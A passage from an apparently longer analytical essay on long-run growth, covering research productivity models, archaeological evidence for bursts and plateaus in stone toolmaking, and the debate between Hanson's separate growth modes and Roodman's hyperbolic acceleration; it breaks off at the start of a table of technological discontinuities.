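L is the number of researchers, or the population if a fixed share of people do research, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ measures how much progress rises with the number of researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A gives A's growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is above 0, each further percentage improvement takes more research than the last, because people find the easier ideas first.

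If λ = 1 and β = 1, a fixed number of researchers who at first improve technology by 2 per cent a year will add the same absolute amount every year. Growth therefore slows to 1 per cent after 50 years, when technology has doubled, and to 0.5 per cent after 150 years, when it has quadrupled. For growth to stay constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/β. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research drives growth within it, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside it.

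Population growth in Kremer's farming era can still be explosive when ideas get harder to find. With α at two thirds and the same λ and β, the growth rate of population is proportional to p^(2/3) instead of p. This lowers r for population from 2 to 1.67, which is still hyperbolic, because more food produced more people quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Kremer's population data and modern growth rates together imply a λ of about 1.2 and a β of about 0.6. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers gain more from the contact and specialisation that come with having more colleagues than they lose to duplication. The estimate is weak evidence for this because it uses the uncertain ancient data.

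Modern growth gives Kremer a more convincing test of whether technology could have accelerated without any effect of population. To reproduce his long-run pattern, technology's yearly increase would have to be proportional to its fourth power, so each doubling would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such change. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5 to 2 per cent a year during the 19th century, but certainly did not exceed 3.5 per cent in the 20th. This is a serious problem for the view that combinations of inventions alone cause economic growth to explode, though people might still be inventing new kinds of goods faster than productivity improves.

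Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and their colleagues measured research productivity more directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the percentage growth in a measure of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working to improve it. The ratio fell in many fields because research effort had grown greatly without a matching increase in the rate of progress.

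A falling ratio is strong evidence that a researcher doesn't always add the same percentage, but it doesn't fully explain why. Suppose 100 researchers raise a technology's performance from 100 to 110 in one year, and later the same number raise it from 1,000 to 1,010 in a year. By this measure their productivity has fallen by 90 per cent, although they add the same amount as before. The ratio would also fall if researchers increasingly duplicated each other's work, which is a problem of λ rather than β. Kremer had earlier replied to Jones that stable growth might reflect temporary causes, errors in measuring technological change, or some constraint other than invention. Under all these explanations, adding researchers has not raised growth rates proportionally.

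### What would restore the loop

For growth to accelerate again, research effort must rise with technology fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. If L grows as A^s, Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt proportional to A^(1 + λs − β)

Technology grows hyperbolically if λs is greater than β. In Kremer's model of a farming economy, s is 3 when α is two thirds, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Once higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children, s is close to zero or negative. If β is above 0, growth then slows unless the number of researchers increases for some other reason.

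Countries can employ a larger share of their people in research, and a larger share of the world's population can get the education that research requires. Either change can raise growth for decades, but neither share can exceed 100 per cent. Better schools and media of the kind Heylighen describes make each person more effective. They restore the loop only if this effectiveness keeps rising with technology and λs exceeds β when L includes effectiveness too. A return to larger families as people become richer would also restore the loop, although it would reverse the usual pattern of the demographic transition.

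Machines have replaced much physical labour since the industrial revolution, but people have still done the research. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) argues that the expected singularity disappeared when more wealth stopped leading to more people, and that with AI, money could buy researchers instead.

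## Bursts and plateaus in the archaeological record

The growth equations for population and technology produce smooth curves, but archaeologists often describe prehistoric technology as advancing in steps. People used much the same tools for very long periods, then added many new ones within a short time. Some populations lost whole sets of skills, such as making clothing and fire. Other accounts describe a build-up that slowly gathered speed.

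In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) built a model to explain both patterns. They accept that the number of tool types in the archaeological record broadly fits an exponential curve, but note that it can look stepwise on some timescales. There is little evidence for an exponential curve in prehistory. One study they cite is H. C. Lehman's count of outstanding contributions to academic fields such as chemistry and geology. As *Complexity and technological evolution* points out, that count starts to rise with the scientific revolution, so it has little bearing on the Stone Age.

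### Leaps, companion tools and combinations

Each person in the simulated population has a small chance per time step of making a "lucky leap", an invention that doesn't depend on existing tools, such as a fishing net. A leap makes other inventions useful or easy to think of. A net needs weights to sink it, and it may suggest a similar net for catching animals on land. Each leap has between 1 and 20 such companion tools, which people usually find much faster than they make leaps. People can also combine a leap tool with existing tools, but only some combinations are useful.

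Suppose that a population makes one leap per century on average, each leap brings 10 companion tools, and a fifth of all pairs of leap tools give a useful combination. If nobody forgets anything, the model's formulas give these averages:

| Years | Leap tools | Companion tools | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

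Leaps and companion tools accumulate at a constant average rate. The number of combinations grows with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth. In a second version of the model, people can also add a new leap tool to any earlier combination. Each leap then adds a fixed share of the existing stock. If that share is a fifth, the stock doubles about every four leaps, so growth is exponential on average. In a third version, a combination can itself be groundbreaking and bring its own companion tools, and growth is faster than exponential under some settings.

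Any of these versions can also produce bursts without an outside shock. Bursts occur when people quickly find the companion tools and combinations that a leap makes possible, then run out of them and have to wait for the next leap. The curve is smoother if they find them slowly enough that the next leap arrives before they run out.

How uneven progress looks also depends on the timescale. In the example above, the number of leaps typically differs from its average by about 32 per cent over 1,000 years but by only about 3 per cent over 100,000 years. Two archaeologists studying the same process over periods of different lengths could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it was punctuated or smooth.

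### How a society loses many tools at once

In the model, a tool's risk of disappearing falls in proportion to the number of people who know it. When people lose a leap tool, they also lose everything that depends on it. Net weights, for example, have no use without nets. Most losses are small, because most tools are companions or combinations, but occasionally a whole set disappears. People soon reinvent a lost companion tool because they still have a use for it, but they need another rare, lucky invention to recover a lost leap.

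For many parameter settings, gains and losses eventually balance, and the stock of tools settles around a steady level. A population twice as large then keeps four times as many leap tools, because it makes twice as many leaps and each tool lasts twice as long. It keeps 16 times as many combinations of leap tools, since the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of tools. Population has a far stronger effect here than in Henrich's model of skill. This result depends on the assumption that doubling the number of people who know a tool exactly halves the risk of losing it.

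The number of tools a population keeps also depends on how widely knowledge is shared. If 10 people out of 100 know every tool and the other 90 know only half of them, the group keeps about as many tools as a group of fewer than 75 who share all their knowledge. If those 10 specialists hold nearly all the knowledge, the group keeps fewer tools than a group of 50 who share everything. A society could therefore lose technology because a few people started to keep it secret, even if its population stayed the same.

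Tools also disappear when the environment changes and people no longer need them. In simulations where the environment changed about once in 10,000 generations, people built up specialised toolkits, and a single change could cause a large loss of tools. When it changed about once in 100 generations, people accumulated mostly tools that worked in both environments, so they lost a smaller share at each change. Kolodny and colleagues suggest distinguishing these losses from chance losses by comparing populations of different sizes. Environmental change should cause large losses in populations of every size, whereas chance losses should mainly affect small ones.

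### Inventions that change later invention

A leap can also change the conditions for later leaps. In Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman's *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016), some leaps improve the food supply and multiply the population by 1.2 to 1.6. Others, such as writing, cut the rate of tool loss by 10 to 50 per cent. Both kinds raise the number of tools at which gains and losses balance. A 40 per cent larger population, for example, roughly doubles that number even without combinations, and people accumulate tools until they reach it.

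Bursts therefore come in two sizes. An ordinary leap brings a few related tools, while a game-changing one starts a much larger and longer rise. The researchers think game-changing inventions could explain major upheavals such as the beginning of farming, which the 2015 model was less likely to explain fully.

Chance strongly affects the shape of the curve. In two simulations with identical settings, one population's stock of tools rose in clear steps because its game-changing inventions happened to come far apart. In the other, they came closer together and the stock grew more gradually. Human prehistory happened only once, so its steps are weak evidence about the underlying rates.

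Plateaus should also become harder to see as a population grows. With the settings of those two simulations, a tool known to 80 people lasts 1,000 time steps on average, and one known to 800 people lasts 10,000. A large population therefore takes longer to level off after a game-changing invention. These inventions still arrive at the same average rate, so the next one is more likely to come before the rise has ended.

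Kolodny and colleagues note that the conventional periods of the Stone Age became shorter. The Lower Palaeolithic lasted about 3 million years, the Middle about 255,000 and the Upper about 40,000. They suggest that game-changing inventions might have become more frequent as population and culture grew, but their simulations hold the rate of such inventions constant. Like other lists of milestones, these periods are poor evidence of acceleration because archaeologists chose the boundaries after seeing the tools.

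Contact between populations may also cause large bursts. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* extends the model to several populations that invent separately and exchange migrants. Closer contact can produce a large burst because tools from one population can be combined with tools from another for the first time.

### Plateaus caused by copying what is popular

A society may also stay on a plateau because people ignore improvements that someone has already made. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, model people who choose between techniques partly by usefulness and partly by popularity:

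chance of choosing a technique ∝ p^J × e^(βU)

Here p is the share of people who already use the technique and U is its usefulness. β measures transparency, or how well people can tell which technique works better, and J measures popularity bias. If two techniques are equally useful, one used by 1 per cent of people attracts 1 per cent of learners when J is 1, but only about 1 learner in 10,000 when J is 2.

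Suppose that one person in a population of N invents something better while everyone else uses the same old technique. The invention is likely to survive only if, on average, at least one learner in the next round chooses it. This requires an improvement of at least:

(J − 1) × ln(N − 1) / β

When J is 1, the barrier is zero, so even small improvements can spread and progress is gradual. When J is above 1, people don't adopt small improvements, and nothing spreads until someone makes a large enough one. The table gives the formula's results for 1,000 people with β = 1. It assumes that 50 people invent something in each time step and that the change in usefulness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

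| J | Smallest improvement that spreads | Share of inventions large enough | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.69 | about 1 in 4 | less than one step |
| 1.5 | 3.45 | about 1 in 3,600 | about 70 steps |
| 2 | 6.9 | about 1 in 400 billion | billions of steps |

A moderate increase in conformity can therefore turn steady progress into long plateaus, and a further increase can stop progress altogether. But some attention to popularity helps, because it makes people less likely to adopt changes for the worse. In the simulations with β = 0.25, usefulness rose fastest when J was about 1.1.

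The formula also implies that large populations can be more conservative. With a million people and J at 1.5, the smallest improvement that spreads is again about 6.9. Having a thousand times as many inventors doesn't make up for the difficulty of displacing a technique that everybody else uses.

The formula matches simulations in which people judge usefulness without error, but it predicts poorly when they make mistakes. In one simulation with mistakes, 10,000 people moved from plateau to plateau at settings where, according to the formula, this would take an improvement of about 69 standard deviations. The mistakes kept more techniques in use, and this variety helped the population leave plateaus. The theory therefore explains why plateaus form better than it predicts how long they last.

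Archaeologists could test whether conformity caused plateaus in toolmaking. Across 108 simulated jumps, the variety of techniques rose sharply just before people switched to a better one. If conformity was the cause, tools should therefore be unusually varied shortly before a new style takes over. There is no obvious reason to expect this if people were instead waiting for a rare leap.

### Counting the steps in stone toolmaking

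Measurements are needed to tell whether and when bursts occurred, because simulations can only show how they might arise. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) measures complexity by counting the steps in a manufacturing sequence, which it calls procedural units. For example, striking a flake from a cobble would be one step, and preparing the cobble's edge beforehand would be another. *Dataset describing presence or absence of stone tool making techniques in assemblages* (2023) records which techniques appear in published descriptions of archaeological finds, living primates and controlled knapping experiments.

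The primates and the experiments provide a baseline for what toolmakers can do without cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault found that archaeological sequences became significantly more complex than this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. They conclude that people relied on cumulative culture by at least that date. Cumulative culture could have begun earlier, because people can learn a simple technique from one another even when they could have invented it alone.

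*Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* reports an experiment that supports the idea of a low baseline. Researchers gave participants stone-like glass, other raw materials and a baited puzzle box held shut by a rope. Most participants knew nothing about knapping and received no instruction, but they worked out early techniques. Earlier toolmakers, who did not have modern human brains, may have found the same techniques harder to invent.

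*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in a similar period, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. The argument depends on how hard the toolmaking techniques are to learn. People rarely master late Acheulean techniques, or learn to glue and bind stone points to wooden handles, just by watching others.

The date of 600,000 years depends on the method, though. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, took much the same approach as the 2024 study, comparing 1,197 archaeological assemblages, or groups of tools found together, with primate tools and random flaking. He concluded that toolmakers were relying on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago, 1.4 million years earlier than the 2024 study's date. The 2024 study used more data and also included inexperienced human knappers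 in its baseline.

Paige also looked for a point at which technology began to accumulate faster. The best-supported dates fell within the past million years, but he warned that errors in site ages and the large number of recent sites could affect them. A larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case, so the longest manufacturing sequence could appear to increase over time just because archaeologists have found more sites from recent periods. If 1 assemblage in 100 had a very long sequence in every period, a sample of 20 would have an 18 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 500 would have a 99 per cent chance.

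Even if the increase is real, it was "rapid" only by Stone Age standards. If the longest sequence grew steadily from 7 steps to 18 over the past 600,000 years, it doubled about every 440,000 years.

### The dispute over a human revolution

The best-known claim of a sudden change concerns a much later period, about 50,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools became much more common and modern humans were spreading across Eurasia. Their skeletons had looked largely modern for far longer, so behaviour seemed to have changed long after anatomy. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change had reorganised the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. This would explain why several new kinds of behaviour appeared at about the same time. The proposal is hard to test, because such a change need not leave any mark on a fossil skull.

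Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that archaeologists had wrongly generalised from Europe to the whole species. In Africa, blades, bone tools, pigments, long-distance exchange and the use of aquatic foods appear tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution, at sites far apart in time and place rather than all together. On this view, people developed modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later took it to other regions. It seemed to appear suddenly in Europe because modern humans arrived there with much of it already developed.

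Klein replied that the early African examples are rare and sometimes poorly dated, whereas similar objects are common at later sites. The distinction is fair, since an invention can first appear long before it is regularly used. But early examples would also be rare if small, scattered groups kept inventing things and losing them again, which requires no change in the brain.

In the formulas of Kolodny and colleagues, Klein's genetic change would raise each person's chance of making a leap. Doubling that chance would double the steady number of leap tools. Population growth of 41 per cent would have the same effect, because the number of tools rises with the square of the population. The researchers therefore argue that a burst of new technology is not in itself evidence of biological change. They also think it likely that culture, environment and genes all contributed to the large changes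 in human history.

In *The revolution that still isn't* (2023), Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will re-examined the African evidence and found no point at which a complete package of modern behaviours appeared. They also rejected a steady build-up across the whole continent. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change. Scerri and Will attribute this pattern mainly to several interacting causes, especially population size and contact between populations. Their account fits models that include both local invention and loss. However, archaeologists have studied some parts of Africa far more than others, which could exaggerate the regional differences.

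Paige found no qualitative difference in complexity or variability between the stone tools of Neanderthals and those of modern humans in the Pleistocene. This counts against the idea that modern humans had a cognitive advantage that showed in their stoneworking, although the two groups might have differed in language or art without making different stone tools.

The early African finds make a single late origin of modern behaviour unlikely. They don't rule out a genetic change that made existing behaviours more common, but the effects of such a change would be much harder to distinguish from those of growth in population or contact between groups.

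### How the record distorts the pace of change

Preservation can make a constant rate of activity look like acceleration. Suppose that people leave the same number of sites in every period and that erosion destroys half of the surviving sites every 100,000 years. Only about 3 per cent of sites from 500,000 years ago would remain, so the number of sites would appear to double every 100,000 years and grow 32-fold overall. The effect is stronger for materials that decay quickly. For example, a long tradition of woodworking may seem to begin with the oldest surviving piece of wood.

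The oldest known example of a technology is usually younger than the invention itself. Key used the spacing of known finds to estimate that people began making flaked stone tools about 3.89 million years ago, nearly 600,000 years before the start of the record that Paige and Perreault studied. Key cautions that the estimate is more precise than the dating errors justify.

Gaps between layers can make gradual change look sudden. If a population's range of tools gradually doubles over 40,000 years, nobody would notice the change within a lifetime. But if a cave preserves only layers from the beginning and end of that period, an excavator will find twice as many kinds of tool in the upper layer as in the one directly below.

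A gap can also suggest that people lost a technology and later reinvented it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this for the Oldowan tools of Africa in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*. They found no gap between dated sites large enough, relative to the others, to indicate that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. This supports continuity in the basic skill, but people could still have lost particular techniques.

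Dating errors usually have the opposite effect and make sudden change look gradual. Suppose a new technique replaces an old one everywhere within 500 years, and each site's date has a standard error of 5,000 years. Some sites with the old technique would seem thousands of years too young, and some with the new one thousands of years too old, so the two techniques would appear to overlap for about 20,000 years. Averaging across a continent can also make sudden local changes look gradual if each region changes at a different time.

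Newcomers can bring techniques that developed gradually elsewhere, creating an abrupt break in the local record without any rapid invention. But a break in toolmaking is not good evidence that newcomers arrived, because a community that stays in place may also create one. Migration may also leave no visible break. Paige tested the link between migration and stone technology in two well-documented cases, the migration of Ancestral Puebloans within Arizona and the expansion of Austronesian speakers across Oceania. Stone technology reflected these population histories weakly or not at all, probably in part because people changed their tools quickly to suit new circumstances.

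### Which kinds of sudden change archaeologists can detect

Archaeologists are best placed to test whether the long-run growth rate rose. A dating error of 5,000 years matters little when they compare periods that each lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The main danger is bias from the larger number of recent sites, which they can reduce by comparing samples of equal size from each period. Evidence from stone tools suggests that complexity began to rise faster at some time in the past million years, but it isn't enough to establish whether the rate rose only once or continued to increase.

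A jump above the previous trend is much harder to identify. A change that took 2,000 years would span about 80 generations, but it would look instantaneous if the layers recording it were 5,000 years apart. To distinguish a jump from a lasting rise in the growth rate, archaeologists also need a good record of the period that followed. A long, closely dated sequence at one site could provide such a record for that site, but not for a whole region.

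The archaeological record is least suited to showing that one group pulled far ahead of the others. Researchers would have to date neighbouring sites with an error smaller than the time the group stayed ahead, and they would have to know which group made which tools. Stone tools alone seldom identify their makers' ancestry. Where the sea kept groups apart, as it did in Tasmania and mainland Australia, the location of the tools shows which group made them. Even there, archaeologists can more easily compare how far technology had diverged after thousands of years than how quickly either side moved ahead.

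## Farming and industry: continuous acceleration or separate jumps

The world economy grew much faster after people took up farming, and faster again after they industrialised. Both changes may lie on a single hyperbolic curve, along which growth sped up as the economy got larger. If so, growth would keep accelerating until something stopped it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed instead that the economy grew at a roughly constant rate for very long periods and twice switched to a much faster one. In that case, growth would stay steady until another switch, if there is one.

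Both readings can start from the same figures. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimated world output back to one million BC from population figures, inferring income per person from how fast the population was growing. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the past for clues about AI, finds that output and its growth rate rose roughly together in DeLong's data. Hanson used the same series to look for distinct growth modes.

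### How Hanson fitted the modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) replaced DeLong's oldest population figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points. He then looked for the combination of exponential curves that best fit them on a logarithmic scale, so that a 10 per cent error counts equally in a small economy and a large one.

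He first added four exponential curves together, as if a foraging economy and a farming economy grew side by side without affecting each other. The faster-growing economy is at first too small to change the total much, but later dominates it. The sum had an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious era. It seemed to be needed only because industrial growth began more gradually than a sum of the other three curves would allow.

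Hanson therefore preferred three curves, joined by a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is output from the old mode, y is output from the new one, and a sets how sharply the economy switches between them. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. When a is large, the economy follows whichever mode is bigger, and when a is close to 0, growth changes very slowly.

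| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Doublings of world output it added | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

To explain the two values of *a*, Hanson says that farming replaced hunting because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better farm technology.

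This version has an average error of 1.7 per cent, but that figure overstates its advantage over a simple hyperbola, partly because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for the hyperbola. His remaining errors come mostly from fluctuations with a period of 500 to 1,500 years, so the model tends to miss neighbouring data points in the same direction, and the 54 points provide less evidence than independent ones would. A small error also only means that the curve is close to the estimates, which are very uncertain for ancient populations.

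Nobody has observed the world economy doubling in 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, which his model treats as the middle of a long transition. His formula implies growth of about 5 per cent a year in 2000 and 5.5 per cent in 2020, enough to double output in roughly 13 years. According to David Roodman's figures for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

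### Why the transitions were short

As Sandberg notes, each transition took less time than the economy had taken to double under the previous mode. This follows mainly from the size of the speed-up. Suppose that farmers produce 1 per cent of world output and double their output every 909 years, while foragers' output hardly grows. The farmers need about 13 doublings, or 12,000 years, to reach 99 per cent. That is about 5 per cent of the foraging economy's doubling time of 224,000 years. By the same arithmetic, any new mode that grows more than about 14 times as fast as the old one will take over within one doubling time of the old mode.

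Hanson's values of a make the first transition sharper than this and the second more gradual. One measure of a transition's length is the time growth takes to go from 10 per cent to 90 per cent of the way between the old rate and the new one. By that measure, his formula gives about 2,400 years for farming, which is 1 per cent of the previous era's doubling time, and about 430 years for industry, which is nearly half of the previous era's doubling time. Industrialisation therefore took far fewer years but was less abrupt relative to the era before it.

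### From two transitions to a forecast

The switch from hunting to farming cut the doubling time from 224,000 years to 909, making growth about 246 times as fast. The switch to industry cut it to 6.3 years, making growth about 144 times as fast again. A third speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson gets a similar figure, 2.1 weeks, from an earlier growth mode in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, though he acknowledges that bigger brains are not obviously economic output.

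In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that within about a century the economy will switch, over five years, to doubling every month or faster, though it describes the data on the forager and early farming eras as "pretty poor".

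The forecast of one to two weeks depends heavily on the choice of formula. In the sum of four exponentials, which fits almost as well, growth sped up by factors of about 270, 15 and 4. Dividing that model's current doubling time of 15 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 20 days to four years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years when announcing an early version of the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

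The date of a third switch is even less certain. If the industrial mode added as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. The refitted model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the 20th century, but it grew 37-fold.

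Even perfect data on two speed-ups would be of little help in predicting a third. If all three come from the same distribution, the third is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle one or the largest. The chance that it lies between the first two, 144 and 246, is therefore one in three, and the forecast of one to two weeks is based on that range. A standard 95 per cent prediction interval, which assumes that the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, runs from a doubling time of about 50 minutes to one of about 12 years, which is slower than the industrial mode. These estimates also assume that a third transition will happen and that it will resemble the other two.

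### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy is the most careful statistical model of continuous acceleration. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated deviations from it as errors. But a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, and so affects how fast it grows afterwards. Roodman used stochastic calculus to let these random shocks affect later growth.

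In Roodman's equation, the growth rate of world output, apart from the shocks, is proportional to output raised to a power B. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 from data that begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019, with output of $73.6 trillion. This corresponds to an r of about 1.55 in the earlier growth equation.

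He then simulated alternative histories. Of 20 that started in 10,000 BC, one reached infinite output by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. In 10,000 such runs, the median date for reaching infinite output was 1527, and actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs. For runs starting in 2019, he estimated a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way for the median.

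The 16-year range reflects how precisely the data determine the median date. It doesn't include the scatter of individual runs around that date or the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman sees the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shrink as well as explode. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources to a related model, growth used them up, and the explosion turned into a collapse.

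Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it to the data up to a certain date and simulating the next data point. With data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the equation each time. If the equation were right, a given three consecutive results would all be above the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times. The four results since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations.

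Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past. This is good evidence for a distinct industrial transition, because it comes from a model designed to describe growth without one. The slow growth since 1990 is a problem for both readings, since output has fallen behind Hanson's curve as well as Roodman's. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900 without speeding up.

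### Did growth accelerate before industry?

Growth rates rose after 1700 under both readings, so only earlier data can distinguish between them. A hyperbola would fit the whole record better than a single exponential even if growth had sped up only once, around 1700.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for acceleration in the earlier period and found very little support for it. He modelled the population growth rate as proportional to population raised to a power b, which is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's model of population and technology. For data up to 1700, his estimates of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. These estimates rule out Kremer's value but are compatible with exponential growth and with a less steep hyperbola. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are poor. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for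 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Taken at face value, Kremer's figures fit separate growth modes quite well. World population grew by an average of 0.07 per cent a year between 5000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.06 per cent a year between AD 1 and 1500, so growth did not speed up even though the population became 85 times as large. Growth after AD 1 looks faster only when compared with the average from 10,000 BC to AD 1, which includes 5,000 years of very slow growth at the start. Even that difference would disappear if the population in AD 1 had been 231 million instead of 170 million.

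The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, accepted in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that an error of this size was plausible. He argued that it should return people to what they believed before seeing the data. In his view that should be continuous acceleration, because three separate exponentials need more parameters and each particular version is less likely in advance. He added that the data after 1500, which are the best available, show continuous acceleration and fit three exponentials very badly. Garfinkel replied that a messy transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a neat sum of two exponentials. Europeans had also just brought maize and potatoes back from the Americas, which probably raised population growth for reasons largely unrelated to the long-run trend.

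Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of b. Any b above 0 leads to a singularity, so rejecting Kremer's value of 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism.

They also disagreed about archaeologists' counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which serve as a rough measure of regional populations. Many of these records show a burst of growth that researchers link to the start of intensive farming in the region. Christiano answered that random shocks around a smooth trend produce similar bursts, and that researchers may be using the rise in population to decide when farming became "intensive". Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for this question.

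Without good data, the choice between continuous acceleration and separate jumps depends largely on which explanation of growth is more believable. Garfinkel doubts that one equation could cover such different economies. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much property. Farmers produced more by clearing land, breeding animals and spreading crops, while industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a jump harder to explain, unless something made them all change together.

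Roodman knows of no simple theory that produces separate episodes, whereas standard economic models become hyperbolic once people can invest in technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is used twice as well. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, which triples the inputs in the next generation and multiplies output by nine. Hanson's best suggestion is that a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

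Judging from Roodman's own test, the case for a distinct industrial transition seems stronger, but the evidence about farming is too weak to establish a regular series of modes. The choice between continuous acceleration and separate jumps also matters less for the future than it might seem. If each mode lasted the same number of doublings and was a hundred times as fast as the last, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time, so Hanson's pattern also leads to a singularity unless something stops it. Garfinkel thinks that someone fully convinced of the separate jumps should, on that evidence alone, put the chance of at least one more above 50 per cent.

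### What people at the time would have noticed

Farming was under way in the Near East by about 9000 BC and reached Britain, roughly 3,500 kilometres away, around 4000 BC. It therefore spread less than 20 kilometres per generation. The arrival of farmers could transform a valley within a lifetime, but the wider change was too slow for anyone to see. At Hanson's growth rate for the farming era, a village of 100 people would have about 105 after 60 years, and a single bad harvest could hide that gain.

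Farming peoples still came to far outnumber hunter-gatherers. By Kremer's estimates, the Old World had nearly 190 times as many people per square kilometre in 1500 as Australia, where people hunted and gathered. Differences in climate and soil explain part of this gap, which took thousands of years to develop. A farming population that doubled every 909 years would take about 3,000 years to grow tenfold.

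Industrialisation was easier to notice, though not at first. Neither Britain nor the Netherlands had strong, sustained growth in income per person before 1750, and perhaps not before 1800. Early in the 19th century, income per person was growing by about 0.5 per cent a year, enough to make someone 22 per cent richer after 40 years of work. Growth later reached 2 per cent a year, which more than doubles income over 40 years.

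The economic historian Robert Allen, as Garfinkel summarises him, explains why the change built up slowly and then sustained itself. Expanding trade raised English wages, especially in textile manufacturing, while coal was unusually cheap. Inventing machines that burned coal and saved labour was therefore profitable in England, though it would not have been in a country with low wages. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. In the 19th century, these conditions supported steam technology and organised research, which kept growth going after the gains from trade would have run out. Christiano responded that if growth had already sped up a great deal before this tipping point, forecasters most need to predict that earlier acceleration.

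A fast-growing group can also raise the world's average growth rate while its own growth rate stays constant. Suppose that a country with 1 per cent of world output grows by 5 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 0.1 per cent. World growth is about 0.15 per cent at first, about 0.8 per cent after 60 years, and about 2.2 per cent after 90 years. Anyone who watched only total world output would see a sudden acceleration, although the fast-growing country was visible from the start.

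How far such a country gets ahead depends on how soon others copy it. After a century, an economy whose income per person grows by 2 per cent a year is seven times as rich as one whose income stays the same. Britain kept its early lead for several generations, but other countries adopted its methods and improved on them, and by the early 20th century the United States had overtaken it. Neither the transition to farming nor the transition to industry gave one small group a decisive lead within a few years.

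### Technologies that jumped ahead of their trends

Single technologies can change far more abruptly than whole economies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps above the previous trend and measured them in years of progress. If a quantity grows by 2 units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to fall well outside it.

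A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump (years of progress) |
|---|---|---|
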